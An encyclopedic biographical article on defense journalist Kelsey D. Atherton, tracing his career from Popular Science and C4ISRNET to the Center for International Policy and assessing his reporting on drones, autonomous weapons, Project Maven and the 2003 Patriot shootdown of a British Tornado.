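# Kelsey D. Atherton: career and writing on drones, autonomous weapons and military AI

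## Education and career, from Popular Science to the Center for International Policy

Kelsey D. Atherton is an American journalist and editor who writes about military technology, especially drones, autonomous weapons and the software that armed forces use to find targets. He began covering defense for the magazine Popular Science in 2013, moved to the trade publication C4ISRNET, and then freelanced. Since November 2023 he has worked at the Center for International Policy (CIP), a progressive foreign-policy research and advocacy organization in the United States, where he edits the International Policy Journal (IPJ). Nearly everything on record about his career comes from author notes, employers' announcements and his own newsletter, which agree on the outline but leave some dates imprecise.

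Several terms recur in his work. A drone is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no one aboard, steered either by a person remotely or by its own software. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The two categories overlap only in part. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot decides when to fire its missile. A ship's gun that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself is an autonomous weapon, though not a drone. A machine with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, so its software may find a target and calculate the shot but cannot fire without that approval. C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and refers to the military's systems for gathering and passing on information.

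### Tulane and Popular Science

Atherton studied political science and history at Tulane University in New Orleans, graduating in 2011. His Popular Science profile is the only source for the degree and for the dates when his status at the magazine changed. He became a contributor in February 2013. During his first week, a memo on targeted killing was released and North Korea conducted a nuclear test. He worked full time as a contributor until October 2016, then as a staff writer until September 2017. Magazines generally put staff writers on the payroll and pay contributors for what they write, so the 2016 change probably affected the terms he worked under more than the work itself.

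Atherton has twice described how he got his start. In an early 2021 newsletter, he wrote that he "wouldn't be in this field at all" without the "generous trial and start" that Popular Science gave him in February 2013. Both accounts are his own, but he had little reason to get the story wrong.

### C4ISRNET and the Defense News question

His second staff job was at C4ISRNET, a trade publication for the defense industry and the military. Atherton says the job lasted two years but doesn't give a start or end date. Press notices from the publisher, Sightline Media Group, place him there in November 2018, when Gildea (2018), in *C4ISRNET’s Kelsey Atherton published in New York Times Magazine*, called him a staff writer, and in June 2019, when Gildea (2019), in *Sightline journalists win Aerospace Media Awards in Paris*, called him a C4ISRNET reporter.

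It is less clear when he left C4ISRNET. The site published his work on 25 March 2020 with an author note in the present tense. By 23 July he was writing for Breaking Defense, a competing trade site, about the principles that US intelligence agencies had just released for the ethical use of AI. A staff writer would not normally report for a competitor, so he most likely left between those two dates. Counting back two years puts his start in the spring or summer of 2018, or a little earlier if he was rounding down. It cannot have been much later, because one of his C4ISRNET articles was about the drones that exploded near a speech by Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in August 2018. That leaves some months after September 2017 for which his profile lists no employer.

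Defense News, often mentioned alongside C4ISRNET in accounts of these years, does not appear to have been a separate job for Atherton. He lists only C4ISRNET as a staff post in his own profile. However, according to a March 2020 C4ISRNET note, he blogged for C4ISRNET, Fifth Domain, Defense News and Military Times, and in 2021 he called the reporter Valerie Insinna "my former Defense News colleague."

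The explanation is that Sightline owned all four titles. Defense News covered weapons programs, military budgets and defense companies; Fifth Domain covered cybersecurity; and C4ISRNET covered battlefield technology such as networks and sensors. Staff at the different titles were colleagues, and a blogger at one could have his work run on the others. In the 2019 notice, Gildea described Insinna as the air warfare reporter for Defense News and Atherton as a reporter for C4ISRNET. Saying that Atherton "worked at Defense News" therefore confuses his job at C4ISRNET with one at a sister publication. He wrote for Defense News, but there is no sign that he held a separate post there.

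The titles later moved closer together, which adds to the confusion. On 15 July 2020, eight days before Atherton's Breaking Defense article, Sightline announced that C4ISRNET would stop printing its own magazine and fill a regular section of Defense News instead, starting with the August issue. Fifth Domain's reporting would move to a cyber channel on C4ISRNET's website. A single executive editor, Mike Gruss, oversaw the company's business-to-government titles and also edited Defense News, according to Gildea (2020), in *Changes to Defense News, C4ISRNET and Federal Times announced*. The reorganization came too late to explain a shared author note from March. In his profile, Atherton gives no reason for leaving.

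At C4ISRNET he produced a newsletter, Tomorrow Wars, alongside his industry reporting. From 2018 to 2020 he and several friends also ran Fellow Travelers, a volunteer blog on progressive foreign policy, so he was editing political argument for most of his time in the trade press. According to the C4ISRNET note, he also wrote, commissioned and edited posts for a group blog that covered international security and political science fiction.

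### The Aerospace Media Awards

Atherton won the Aerospace Media Award for the best submission on "un-manned systems," the organizers' term for drones and related machines, in both 2019 and 2020. The awards' *2020 Award Winners List* includes both winning articles, which C4ISRNET published. The 2019 article was "An explosion in Venezuela brings gimmick drones to the political battlefield." The 2020 article, "Stealthy no more? Can the Army secure an American-made quadcopter?", was about small four-rotor drones. Business Travel News' *Aerospace Media Awards* (2019), a trade newsletter's report of the results, confirms the 2019 winner and article, making the win one of the few facts of his career recorded by a source other than Atherton, an employer or a prize-giver. The 2020 win is supported only by the organizers' list and his own profile, but those are sufficient sources for a prize.

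The prize is limited evidence of the quality of Atherton's reporting, because it goes to one submitted piece rather than a year's work or a body of work. The judges consider only what people send in. In a call for nominations a few years earlier, Business Travel News (2016) told readers that entry was completely open and that journalists could nominate themselves. The organizers say the Aerospace Media Awards honor people who have made "a significant contribution to aerospace journalism and publishing," which is too broad to show what the judges compare. The closest thing to a list of criteria is a second-hand account of the 2026 round by fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants and prizes, which gives them as journalistic quality, storytelling, imagery and impact. It is unclear whether the judges used the same criteria in 2019.

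The awards also have ties to the aerospace industry. The dinner has alternated between Paris and London to match the big air shows, and companies that make aircraft and weapons sponsor many of the categories. In 2019 Lockheed Martin sponsored the military aviation prize and Boeing sponsored the prize for technology writer of the year. The organizers listed no sponsor for Atherton's category that year, but by 2026 it was sponsored by General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which builds the Reaper drone. The recognition therefore came from within the business he was covering, where people thought well of two articles with rather skeptical headlines, though sponsorship does not show that a company had a say in the judging.

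The Defence Media Awards, a separate set of prizes, have a nearly identical category, so the two are easily confused. Atherton did not win there, but the *2020 Award Winners List* names him among five nominees for best young defence journalist in 2019, when Megan Eckstein of USNI News won. The uncrewed-systems prize went to Jen Judson of Defense News in 2019 and to Richard Scott in 2020.

### Freelance work, 2020 to 2023

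For a little over three years after leaving C4ISRNET, Atherton had no listed staff job. He worked from Albuquerque, New Mexico, selling articles to several outlets and writing his own newsletter, Wars of Future Past, which offered paid subscriptions.

Breaking Defense was among the first of those outlets. Besides the July 2020 article on AI ethics, his work there included *US Should Work With UN To Secure 5G Spectrum*, on the Pentagon's need for radio frequencies that its allies can share, and reporting on defenses against drones. Also in 2020, the weekly foreign-policy newsletter Critical State recommended his article on the secrecy around American drone strikes. He later wrote columns for Critical State, which The World carried. One includes a photograph from March 2023, so the arrangement lasted into his final year as a freelancer.

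Atherton returned to Popular Science early in 2021, this time as a contributor with no staff title. He told his newsletter readers that he had begun contributing again "a few weeks ago" and had written six stories so far. That issue is undated, but he mentions in it that the magazine, which first appeared in 1872, would turn 149 that May. In *Speculative Friction*, an issue with a reader survey that closed on 30 April 2021, he discussed his latest story for the magazine, on the Navy's MQ-25A Stingray, a drone that refuels other aircraft in flight. He was still writing for the magazine steadily at the end of 2022. Popular Science's *More from Kelsey D. Atherton* lists pieces from 22 November, on a jetpack program at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and 2 December, on the year's best inventions for defense and emergency services.

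His author notes list many other outlets, though the evidence for them is uneven. The best documented is the New York Times Magazine, which ran his "Are killer robots the future of war?" in November 2018, when he was on C4ISRNET's staff and before his later freelance years. He wrote "The Military's Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun" for The Daily Beast, as well as an argument for leaving deep-sea exploration to robots, prompted by the loss of a submersible on a dive to the Titanic in June 2023. Brookings, the Washington research institute, published him as a guest author. He counts an article for Military.com, on how Silicon Valley was helping the Pentagon automate the search for targets, among his notable works but gives no date for it.

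Foreign Policy published work Atherton wrote with Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The author note, also undated, lists Atherton as a contributing writer for Popular Science. That title fits the years before October 2016, but also 2021 to 2023.

In his Popular Science profile, Atherton claims bylines in Slate, Scientific American and Aviation Week, and CIP's biographical note adds The Atlantic, but neither gives titles or dates. CIP and The Daily Beast also list Slate, though freelancers usually supply such notes themselves. There is no particular reason to doubt any of the four bylines, but the notes don't show how often he wrote for these publications, and a biography can list a publication on the basis of a single article.

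### The Center for International Policy

In November 2023 Atherton gave up what he called his "freelance hodgepodge of journalism income streams" and took a full-time job at CIP. He gave that month in *International Policy Journaling*, a July 2025 message to subscribers of his newsletter, *Wars Of Future Past*. The newsletter's publishing record supports the date. He sent seven issues between February and November 2023 and a collective letter to its host, Substack, that December, then nothing for more than nineteen months. He also stopped charging for it. His Popular Science profile still describes him as a regular contributor "today," so it evidently predates the move.

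Unlike Atherton's earlier employers, CIP campaigns as well as doing research. Its vice president for government affairs spent more than a decade as a lobbyist, and its executive vice president, Matthew Duss, advised Senator Bernie Sanders on foreign policy from 2017 to 2022. Its main subjects include arms sales and American military aid. Several of Atherton's new colleagues work to restrict where military equipment goes, whereas at C4ISRNET he had written for people who make, buy and use it.

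His job also changed from reporting to editing. The Center for International Policy's *Who we are* page still listed him as Chief Editor in October 2026, and CIP described his work as editing, commissioning and publishing the IPJ. Atherton described the job similarly in a 2025 message to subscribers, adding that he also promoted the journal. He called the IPJ the "spiritual and ideological successor" to Fellow Travelers, the volunteer blog from his C4ISRNET years, except that CIP's money now let him pay the writers. He was still doing some writing of his own, and told subscribers they could find his latest piece at MSNBC.

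## News reporting for general readers and for the defense industry

Before he became an editor, Atherton spent about a decade reporting on the same subject for two audiences. Popular Science readers follow technology out of interest, and he could not assume they knew how nuclear tests are detected. At C4ISRNET, according to his Popular Science profile, he covered "defense industry news for an industry audience." For both audiences, he often started with an official statement or a video and used public information to work out what it could mean.

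### First stories at Popular Science

On 4 February 2013, NBC published a leaked Justice Department white paper on targeted killing, the American policy of singling out and killing suspected terrorists abroad. Reporters quickly named the paper the "drone memo." The next day, PBS NewsHour's *Leaked Drone Memo Creates More Questions Than Answers* (2013) called the drone "a radical departure from traditional warfare."

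Atherton objected to the name in Popular Science's *Stop Calling It The Drone Memo*. The department had mentioned "pilotless aircraft or so-called smart bombs" as possible tools, but its rules applied to any weapon. He listed attacks carried out without drones, including a 2007 AC-130 gunship strike in Somalia on a militant leader, who survived, and the 2011 commando raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He concluded that the policy, not the aircraft, made this kind of war new.

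He quoted only the white paper and the public record of past strikes, not interviews. Popular Science later corrected three errors in his list of strikes. He had misidentified the targets of two 2009 attacks and left out the 2007 one. These errors don't undermine his argument, which requires only that some strikes were made without drones. His own remark that sending people is riskier than using a drone or a missile is a more serious problem. He did not address the objection that a government that can kill without risking its own people may do so more often, in which case the technology helps shape the policy.

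On 12 February the US Geological Survey detected a magnitude 5.1 earthquake in North Korea. That day, Atherton explained in Popular Science's *How Did We Know North Korea Tested A Nuke?* why seismographs are the best instrument for detecting a nuclear test. After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, most testing moved underground. A deep enough test chamber traps the radioactive particles that other detectors pick up and masks the change in air pressure, but the shock still travels through the ground. After North Korea's first test, in 2006, the international test-ban organization narrowed down the location within two hours, even though some intelligence estimates put the explosion at less than a fifteenth the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

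Atherton wrote that seismic readings showed the new explosion was stronger than North Korea's previous test, but that determining its exact size could take months or years. He ended by complaining about people who were already speculating about what the largest possible North Korean bomb would do to New York City.

The two events were eight days apart, so Atherton's "first week" is approximate. Both articles were out by 15 February, when Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, quoted the first article in *Droning On About Drones* (2013).

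### Ukraine's SkyKnight

Ten years later Atherton was still writing for Popular Science in much the same way. On 19 August 2023 Ukraine's Ministry of Defense used Telegram to announce a small armed drone called the SkyKnight. *Ukraine claims it built a battle drone called SkyKnight* drew on the ministry's post, an image, comments from Samuel Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses and published work by Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations.

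He described the drone in the image as a compact machine with four arms and eight rotors, exposed wires and batteries strapped on top. Its appearance suggested to him that the builders had used hobbyist parts and cared more about easy assembly than looks. His other details came from the ministry, which said that the drone carried a 2.5-kilogram bomb, that a pilot who knew ordinary commercial drones could learn to fly it in about a week, and that it could keep flying toward a target the operator had chosen even after losing contact.

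Atherton explained that a homemade drone mattered because Ukrainian troops depended on small drones from DJI, a Chinese company that had stopped selling to both sides. He also wrote that bombing from quadcopters had been a regular occurrence in eastern Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. That may be slightly overstated, since CTC Sentinel (2025), a West Point journal on terrorism, describes only "some small-scale use" there in those years.

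The word "claims" in the headline is accurate, because a report like this can establish that a system exists, roughly what it looks like and what its makers say it can do, but not how well it works in combat. That would include how often the SkyKnight hits, how many get through Russian jamming, and whether the automatic mode finds a moving vehicle. Bendett said the bomb could be devastating against infantry, but he was reasoning from videos of similar attacks by other drones. Atherton also left unclear whether the SkyKnight drops its bomb and returns or blows itself up. He described it as carrying a bomb, then grouped it with "self-detonating drone weapons."

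He ended with Bendett's comment that Ukraine would have to make enough SkyKnights for them to matter. Newsweek Japan later reported that 99 percent of the drones Ukraine's forces use are made in Ukraine, though that figure covers drones overall and doesn't show how many SkyKnights were made. The same article reproduces posts from the day of the announcement that say the ministry was clearing a "SkyKnight2" for military use. If that name is right, the drone whose debut Atherton covered was probably not the first version.

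### C4ISRNET and the gimmick drone

On 4 August 2018, something exploded in the air over Caracas during an event President Maduro was attending. His government called it an assassination attempt by drone. Three days later, C4ISRNET published Atherton's article *A drone explosion in Venezuela brings gimmick drones to the political battlefield* (2018), which won him his first Aerospace Media Award.

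Atherton had no independent witness, so he checked the official story against the drone's specifications. The interior minister had identified the drones as DJI M600s, and a video that Maduro shared seemed to fit. An M600 costs about $5,000, flies at up to 40 miles an hour and can lift 12 pounds. Launched from two miles away, it would arrive in three minutes, leaving guards little time to react, so an attack was possible. But the government said each drone had carried only about two pounds of explosive, and Atherton found it odd that assassins would buy such a capable drone and use so little of its capacity. He thought the military's claim to have jammed one drone was plausible, because jammed drones often wobble before they come down. The attackers might then have set off the bomb to keep it from being captured.

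Much of the article covers products that readers in the industry could buy or sell. A Bard College survey had counted 235 products for detecting or stopping drones, and the Pentagon had asked for $1.5 billion for such defenses in its 2019 budget. Atherton quoted a statement from one manufacturer, Dedrone, and reported that another, DroneShield, was sharing news of the explosion as evidence of the danger. He made clear what both companies sold. Their statements show how the industry used the event, but they are weak evidence that its products would have stopped the attack. Atherton himself thought such tools "might help in a pinch."

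Atherton concluded by comparing the Caracas incident to what he called "gimmick drones." Between about 2013 and 2015, companies filmed drones delivering products to get attention for something else, because reporters would cover anything with a drone in it. He thought the incident looked like a violent version of this tactic. A new armed group could use the spectacle to announce itself, and Maduro could use his survival to rally supporters. Atherton left open who had done it and why.

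Atherton judged from the video that the drone had exploded too high to injure anyone. This was doubtful from the start, since the government said the blasts had injured seven soldiers, according to Forero and Vyas in *Venezuela Says Drone Attack Targeted President Maduro*. He also played down any "age of drone assassinations," while Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Approaching a "New Normal"* (2018), published the same month, presented the attack as the possible start of an era of terrorism by drone. Trench Art's *Remember When Someone Tried to Assassinate the Venezuelan President Using Explosive Drones?* recounts that an opposition figure later told CNN he was behind the attack. If he was telling the truth, the attackers may have meant to kill Maduro and failed. Atherton's gimmick label would still fit, because he defined it by the attack's effect, not its motive. That makes the label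 useful for describing how such events play out in public, but hard to disprove without a successful killing.

He used the idea again for general readers after two drones exploded above the Kremlin on 3 May 2023. In Popular Science's *Stunt or sinister* he quoted his own 2018 passage, and the two articles differ mostly because their audiences do. He left out the product survey, the budget request and the manufacturers, and instead explained what a gimmick drone is and why a gun, poison or a car bomb is a more practical way to kill one person. He relied on two Radio Liberty reporters, who had worked out from videos that the drones arrived about 16 minutes apart and from opposite directions.

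This time he discussed motive in more depth. He doubted that Russia had staged the attack, because that would make its air defenses look inept. He thought the operators may have wanted to prove that Moscow's airspace was open, as a young West German pilot had done by landing a small plane in Red Square in 1987. He said no one could be sure without knowing the type of drone or who flew it.

### Tomorrow Wars

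Atherton had more freedom in Tomorrow Wars, his C4ISRNET newsletter, which came out every two weeks. The fourth issue, *36°26'13.3"N 117°08'59.4"W* (Atherton, 2019), opens with University of Tokyo researchers who scanned ordinary sticks, joined them with 3D-printed parts and taught the assembled sticks to walk. The researchers had no military purpose, but Atherton put the military value at "more than zero" and asked whether soldiers might throw a stick that would distract a guard by walking off.

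Atherton also wrote about a climbing robot that NASA had built for science, and imagined it clinging to a wall as a lookout. He then reported that Russia had announced more trials of the Marker, a ground robot for learning how soldiers and machines might fight together, and that DARPA and the US Marines were testing robots with small infantry units. He noted that the Marines kept their robots at the edges as scouts, while the Russians seemed to be putting an armed one in front. He thought the contrast was worth watching but did not claim it was settled doctrine.

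Everything in the issue appears to come from published research and announcements, and he quoted no one. Much of it is speculation, which is reasonable in a newsletter because he repeatedly says that he is speculating. In his profile he calls Tomorrow Wars "more human-focused" than his other work for the site. In this issue he did focus on the soldiers who would work beside the robots, but he gave little attention to the people the robots might be used against.

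### Weapons after their debut

Early in 2021, soon after returning to Popular Science, Atherton criticized his own trade in his personal newsletter. He had searched the magazine's archive for its first mention of a future war and found an 1896 essay by a Canadian civil servant, William Dawson Le Sueur, who expected law and treaties to bring war to an end. Atherton was struck by how little the essay resembled modern technology journalism. He wrote that the enthusiast press, his term for magazines like his own, covers a new missile, robot or targeting tool when it is unveiled, but that reporters have "mostly moved on" by the time soldiers are routinely killing people with it. He tried to keep in mind, he wrote, how his own "glib description of an autonomous missile" would read after such a missile had killed people.

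He made an exception for the F-35, the American stealth fighter. Because it has lasted so long and is the only fighter of its kind, reporters have had years to write about its costs and faults, and readers already know the story when a new problem appears. He thought this was why it became such a strong symbol of military excess. A small drone that is replaced within a year or two never builds up such a record. The F-35 article he rated highest was by Valerie Insinna, who wrote it for The New York Times after covering the aircraft for the trade press. Her trade experience may have helped, since following a program for years is a large part of that job.

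Atherton offered no count to support the criticism, but his own headlines fit it fairly well. A Popular Science index lists more than 60 of them from late 2022 to August 2023, and somewhat more than half are about equipment that was new, planned or still in testing. Many are in the future tense, such as "The Mayhem drone will aim to collect intelligence at hypersonic speeds." About ten are about weapons already in service, such as the Reaper drone, the Patriot missile and cluster munitions. Most of those were tied to recent news, usually a shipment to Ukraine or, for the Reaper, a crash in the Black Sea.

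Earlier Popular Science headlines are more skeptical than the criticism might suggest. One is "Don't believe the hype about Russia's hypersonic missile," and another calls a Royal Navy jetpack demonstration "astonishing—and impractical." But even skeptical coverage of a weapon's debut does not tell readers what happened once the weapon was in use.

*Survivors of America's first atomic bomb test want their place in history*, published in Popular Science, is the clearest exception in his own work. It came out of his visit to the Trinity site in New Mexico, where the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. He went on 1 April 2017, one of the two days a year when the site was open to the public, and about two dozen protesters stood outside. The article is the most thoroughly reported of this group, and it comes first among the notable works in his profile.

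Its main witness is Darryl Gilmore, who was a student in 1945. Hours after the test, he was driving about 17 miles from the site when a sergeant in an Army convoy warned him of poison gas in the area and told him to get out fast. His skin reddened and peeled over the following days. He later had skin and prostate cancer, and his parents and sister died of cancer. Atherton compared Gilmore's account with an Army report from July 1945, which said that "no evacuations had to be made," and the visitors' pamphlet, which did not mention civilians. Tina Cordova, who co-founded a group for people living downwind, told Atherton that 40,000 people had lived in the four surrounding counties.

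He also checked the survivors' case. Cordova's group had written that a millionth of a gram of plutonium in the body will cause cancer, and he corrected this to say that it raises the risk. A 2010 draft report by federal researchers found that earlier studies had left out the radiation people took in through food, water and air, which could have been a significant danger. Ranching families drank milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. But no one had properly measured the harm, and Atherton did not claim that fallout had caused any particular person's cancer.

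When Atherton wrote, federal compensation for people living downwind of nuclear tests covered parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona but not New Mexico. Congress included Trinity's victims for the first time in July 2025, Axios reported in *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). People who spent a year in New Mexico between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed a listed cancer have until the end of 2027 to claim $100,000, according to *RECA eligibility information* from Senator Heinrich's office. The list does not include skin or prostate cancer, the two kinds that Gilmore described to Atherton.

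## Explaining autonomous weapons and how military AI fails

Most of Atherton's news stories cover one machine or event. In four longer articles between 2018 and 2023, he explained how software is taking over parts of the decision to kill and how it can get that decision wrong. He based them mainly on interviews, contracts, official investigations and academic papers.

### The argument over autonomous weapons

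*Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* (2018), Atherton's article for The New York Times Magazine, opens with an invented scene. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border in the snow, each side with an armed robot that can identify threats by itself. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots are firing at people. A dozen soldiers are killed or injured, and either government can blame the other.

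In this scene, the Russian robot's sensors correctly detect real gunfire, but the robot misinterprets it. A nervous human guard could make the same mistake, though human guards might have had a few seconds to shout, take cover or hold back.

The scene was based on a real machine, THeMIS, a robot on small tank treads made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. It can carry a machine-gun turret with cameras and software that tracks targets. A person controls it, and the company insisted that this would not change. Atherton wrote that the components already existed for a robot that could pick out and target likely combatants by itself. His later articles suggest that the hardest part, software that reliably identifies what the cameras show, was still missing.

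Atherton's main source was Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. Work reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for one that chooses all its targets itself after a person launches it. His example was a weapon that surveys a battlefield and attacks the tank it judges to be the commander's. Few or no weapons met that definition. The usual definition is broader, and some weapons that meet it are decades old. Atherton described the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radar stations and crashes into them, and Aegis, the US Navy's air-defense system, which engineers designed for Soviet attacks of up to 60 cruise missiles at once. Work said Aegis has an automatic setting in which "the machine makes all the decisions."

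Given these examples, Atherton's statement that using a lethal weapon against combatants "has always been a decision made by a human being" is true only if launching a Harpy counts as the decision. Diplomats face the same problem of definition. Liz O'Sullivan, a technology executive who campaigns for a ban, told the podcast Flash Forward in 2021 that negotiators would have to do a lot of work just to define their terms.

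Tony Cerri, who had overseen data science and simulations at the US Army's training command, made the case for autonomous weapons. He imagined soldiers in a city fighting an enemy that uses civilians as shields. He argued that the soldiers would make mistakes because they couldn't keep track of everything. A robot, he said, could take in far more data within milliseconds and choose the moment and the weapon that would do the least harm to bystanders.

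Atherton compared this to the case for self-driving cars and objected that both overlook emergent behavior, which a machine's designers did not plan. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognize a truck crossing a Florida highway and drove under it, killing the car's owner. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He also described two booksellers' pricing programs that reacted to each other until a $70 biology textbook cost $23 million. This is the closest of his examples to the border scene, where two machines also respond to each other.

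These cases show that machines fail in unfamiliar ways, but not that they fail more often than people. Cerri could accept them all and still be right that robots would kill fewer civilians overall. Settling that question would require error rates for soldiers and machines doing the same job, which neither he nor Atherton had. Atherton's objection works better as a warning about preparation, because armies have long experience with the mistakes of tired or frightened soldiers and very little with software errors.

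Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted humans to control both the selection of a target and the decision to use force against it. This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because a soldier who presses the button after software chooses the target has made only the second decision. Pauline Shanks Kaurin, a military ethicist, said that people justify or condemn acts of war by judging human choices, and that it is unclear what they would judge if machines made the choices. Work thought the United States might one day face an enemy more willing to give machines the authority to kill, but said this was "a long way off." Atherton did not call for a ban or oppose one.

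When he wrote, a United Nations working group had just set out principles for possible rules, the main one being that humans remain responsible for any weapon throughout its life. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already covers booby traps and blinding lasers. Three years later O'Sullivan told Flash Forward that Russia was hard to persuade and that the United States opposed strong regulation, while China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on researching them.

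### Project Maven and software that finds targets

The Pentagon had already begun to hand part of Wareham's first decision to software. Work launched Project Maven in April 2017, and officials wanted computers to lead the search for Islamic State militants in drone video by the end of that year, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Atherton quoted Work at length in 2018 but didn't mention Maven, which is surprising because the article was about machines that choose targets.

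Atherton covered Project Maven in January 2022 in *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, for Military.com. Drones were recording thousands of hours of video that mostly went unwatched. Maven's software would label objects in the video first, so that analysts, who worked in teams of three, could spend their time confirming the labels. Google had a contract for some of this work. When its employees learned of the project in 2018, more than 4,000 signed a letter of protest, a New York Times reporter told Flash Forward. Several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

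Atherton reported on a less familiar program, VIGILANT, using contract documents disclosed under the Freedom of Information Act. The Air Force Research Laboratory hired Kitware, a New York software company, in 2016 to identify objects in satellite images. The stated uses ranged from mapping crop damage to monitoring enemy forces. A second contract, in 2018, also allowed images from aircraft and added change detection, in which software compares new images with old ones to find what has moved. In principle, the military could follow one vehicle across a country until it led to an insurgent network. The contract was worth up to almost $8 million, about a tenth of the price of an F-35A fighter.

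In September 2020 the Air Force asked for recognition software that could learn a new task within hours and, as far as possible, run entirely aboard a satellite or plane. The contract still required a "user-in-the-loop." Atherton pointed out that if the software processes images on board and sends back only its conclusion, the user can approve that conclusion but cannot check it. It is unclear from the passages he quoted whether the images would be sent too, which would let the user check. Still, this is the article's most useful point, because it shows how a system can formally include a human who lacks the information needed to dispute its conclusions.

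His best evidence that users would need to disagree with the software came from Air Force general Daniel Simpson, who described a program trained to recognize a missile from one angle. Shown the same missile from another angle, it was right only 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident in its answers. A person relying on the confidence score would have approved most of the mistakes. Atherton also cited a program that identified a Granny Smith apple with 85 percent confidence, then labeled it an iPod with 99.7 percent confidence after researchers stuck on a piece of paper reading "iPod." The researchers caused that error deliberately, and an enemy would have good reason to do the same.

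Kitware also trained its software on synthetic data, in this case 3D models of objects that no satellite or drone had yet recorded. Atherton imagined a search for a chemical weapons plant in which analysts model the tanks and barrels they expect to see, the software finds a harmless factory that matches, and the military bombs it. He had no example of VIGILANT causing such a strike. The laboratory did not respond to his questions, and Kitware said it did not have permission to discuss the program. The contracts show what the Air Force wanted but don't establish how much of it Kitware managed to build.

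O'Sullivan, who had left the technology company Clarifai over its work on Maven, told Atherton that software trained on records of past drone strikes could repeat their mistakes. Atherton drew a milder conclusion, that AI mostly puts distance between fallible human decisions about what to look for and the "false certainty" of the software's answer.

The Pentagon has since expanded Maven from a video-labeling project into a targeting system, which it was still using in 2026. Atherton had called the project a cautionary tale that hung over Silicon Valley, but the industry's caution did not last. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, pictured Google among six technology companies with defense contracts, alongside Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

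### The Patriot and the Tornado

Atherton's 2022 Brookings study, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, examines a fatal error involving the Patriot. This American air-defense system uses radar and a computer to identify targets and guide missiles toward them. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew believed they were firing in self-defense.

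The British inquiry's report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes several things that had to go wrong first. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked a full picture of which aircraft were in the air.

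Another safeguard was the friend-or-foe signal, a coded reply that an aircraft sends automatically when a radar queries it. The Tornado sent no reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery also had not loaded a simpler code that all coalition aircraft were using. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

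Atherton's account of this is mostly accurate, but it blurs two points. He listed "autonomous operation" of Patriot batteries among the causes. The inquiry's summary used that phrase for a crew working largely cut off from headquarters, but readers of an article on military AI will naturally think of a machine acting alone. He also wrote that automation and its speed were "likely sufficient" by themselves to cause the deaths. They were not, because the inquiry found that a reply to the encrypted friend-or-foe query would have prevented the deaths. A British defense minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame."

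The crew decided to fire, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, which makes the case more troubling for anyone who sees human approval as the main safeguard. In another incident in that war, a Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Atherton quoted a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him." The pilot was killed. John Hawley, a psychologist who had helped the Army study these incidents, wrote that people are very poor at watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs.

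Atherton cited two figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, that help explain why the crews' trust was so dangerous. In 30 days of combat, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. He did not give an error rate, but hypothetical rates illustrate the problem. If the Patriots detected all nine missiles and misread one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, they would produce 41 false alarms, and 82 percent of their alerts would be false. If they misread only one flight in 10,000, there would still be about four false alarms, or 31 percent of alerts, because missiles are so rare compared with friendly flights.

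Planners had expected a heavy attack. With 900 incoming missiles instead of nine, 41 false alarms would be about 4 percent of the alerts, and a crew that stopped to question each alert might be overwhelmed. This supports Atherton's view that the automation suited a different war. But he left out the strongest evidence for automating the system. The board also found that the Patriots had engaged all nine missiles, with eight successes and a probable ninth, and that none of the missiles did any damage.

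He then moved from the Patriot to machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, and warned that training data never captures the full variety of a battlefield. The comparison is looser than he made it seem, because people had programmed the Patriot's criteria. In both cases, though, the designers prepared the system for conditions different from those it encountered.

The Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, but Atherton noted that crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The new requirement would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

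Atherton's main proposal came from Lewis, who argued that an uncrewed system can wait, or move closer for a better look, because this risks only a machine. Atherton endorsed the idea in his last line, urging designers to risk machines before civilians or troops. It is good advice for a scout drone checking whether a figure on a road is armed. It would not have solved the Patriot crew's problem, because waiting would have put them at risk if the missile had been real. Atherton also recommended trying to fool AI systems before the military buys them, which would apply to both crewed and uncrewed weapons.

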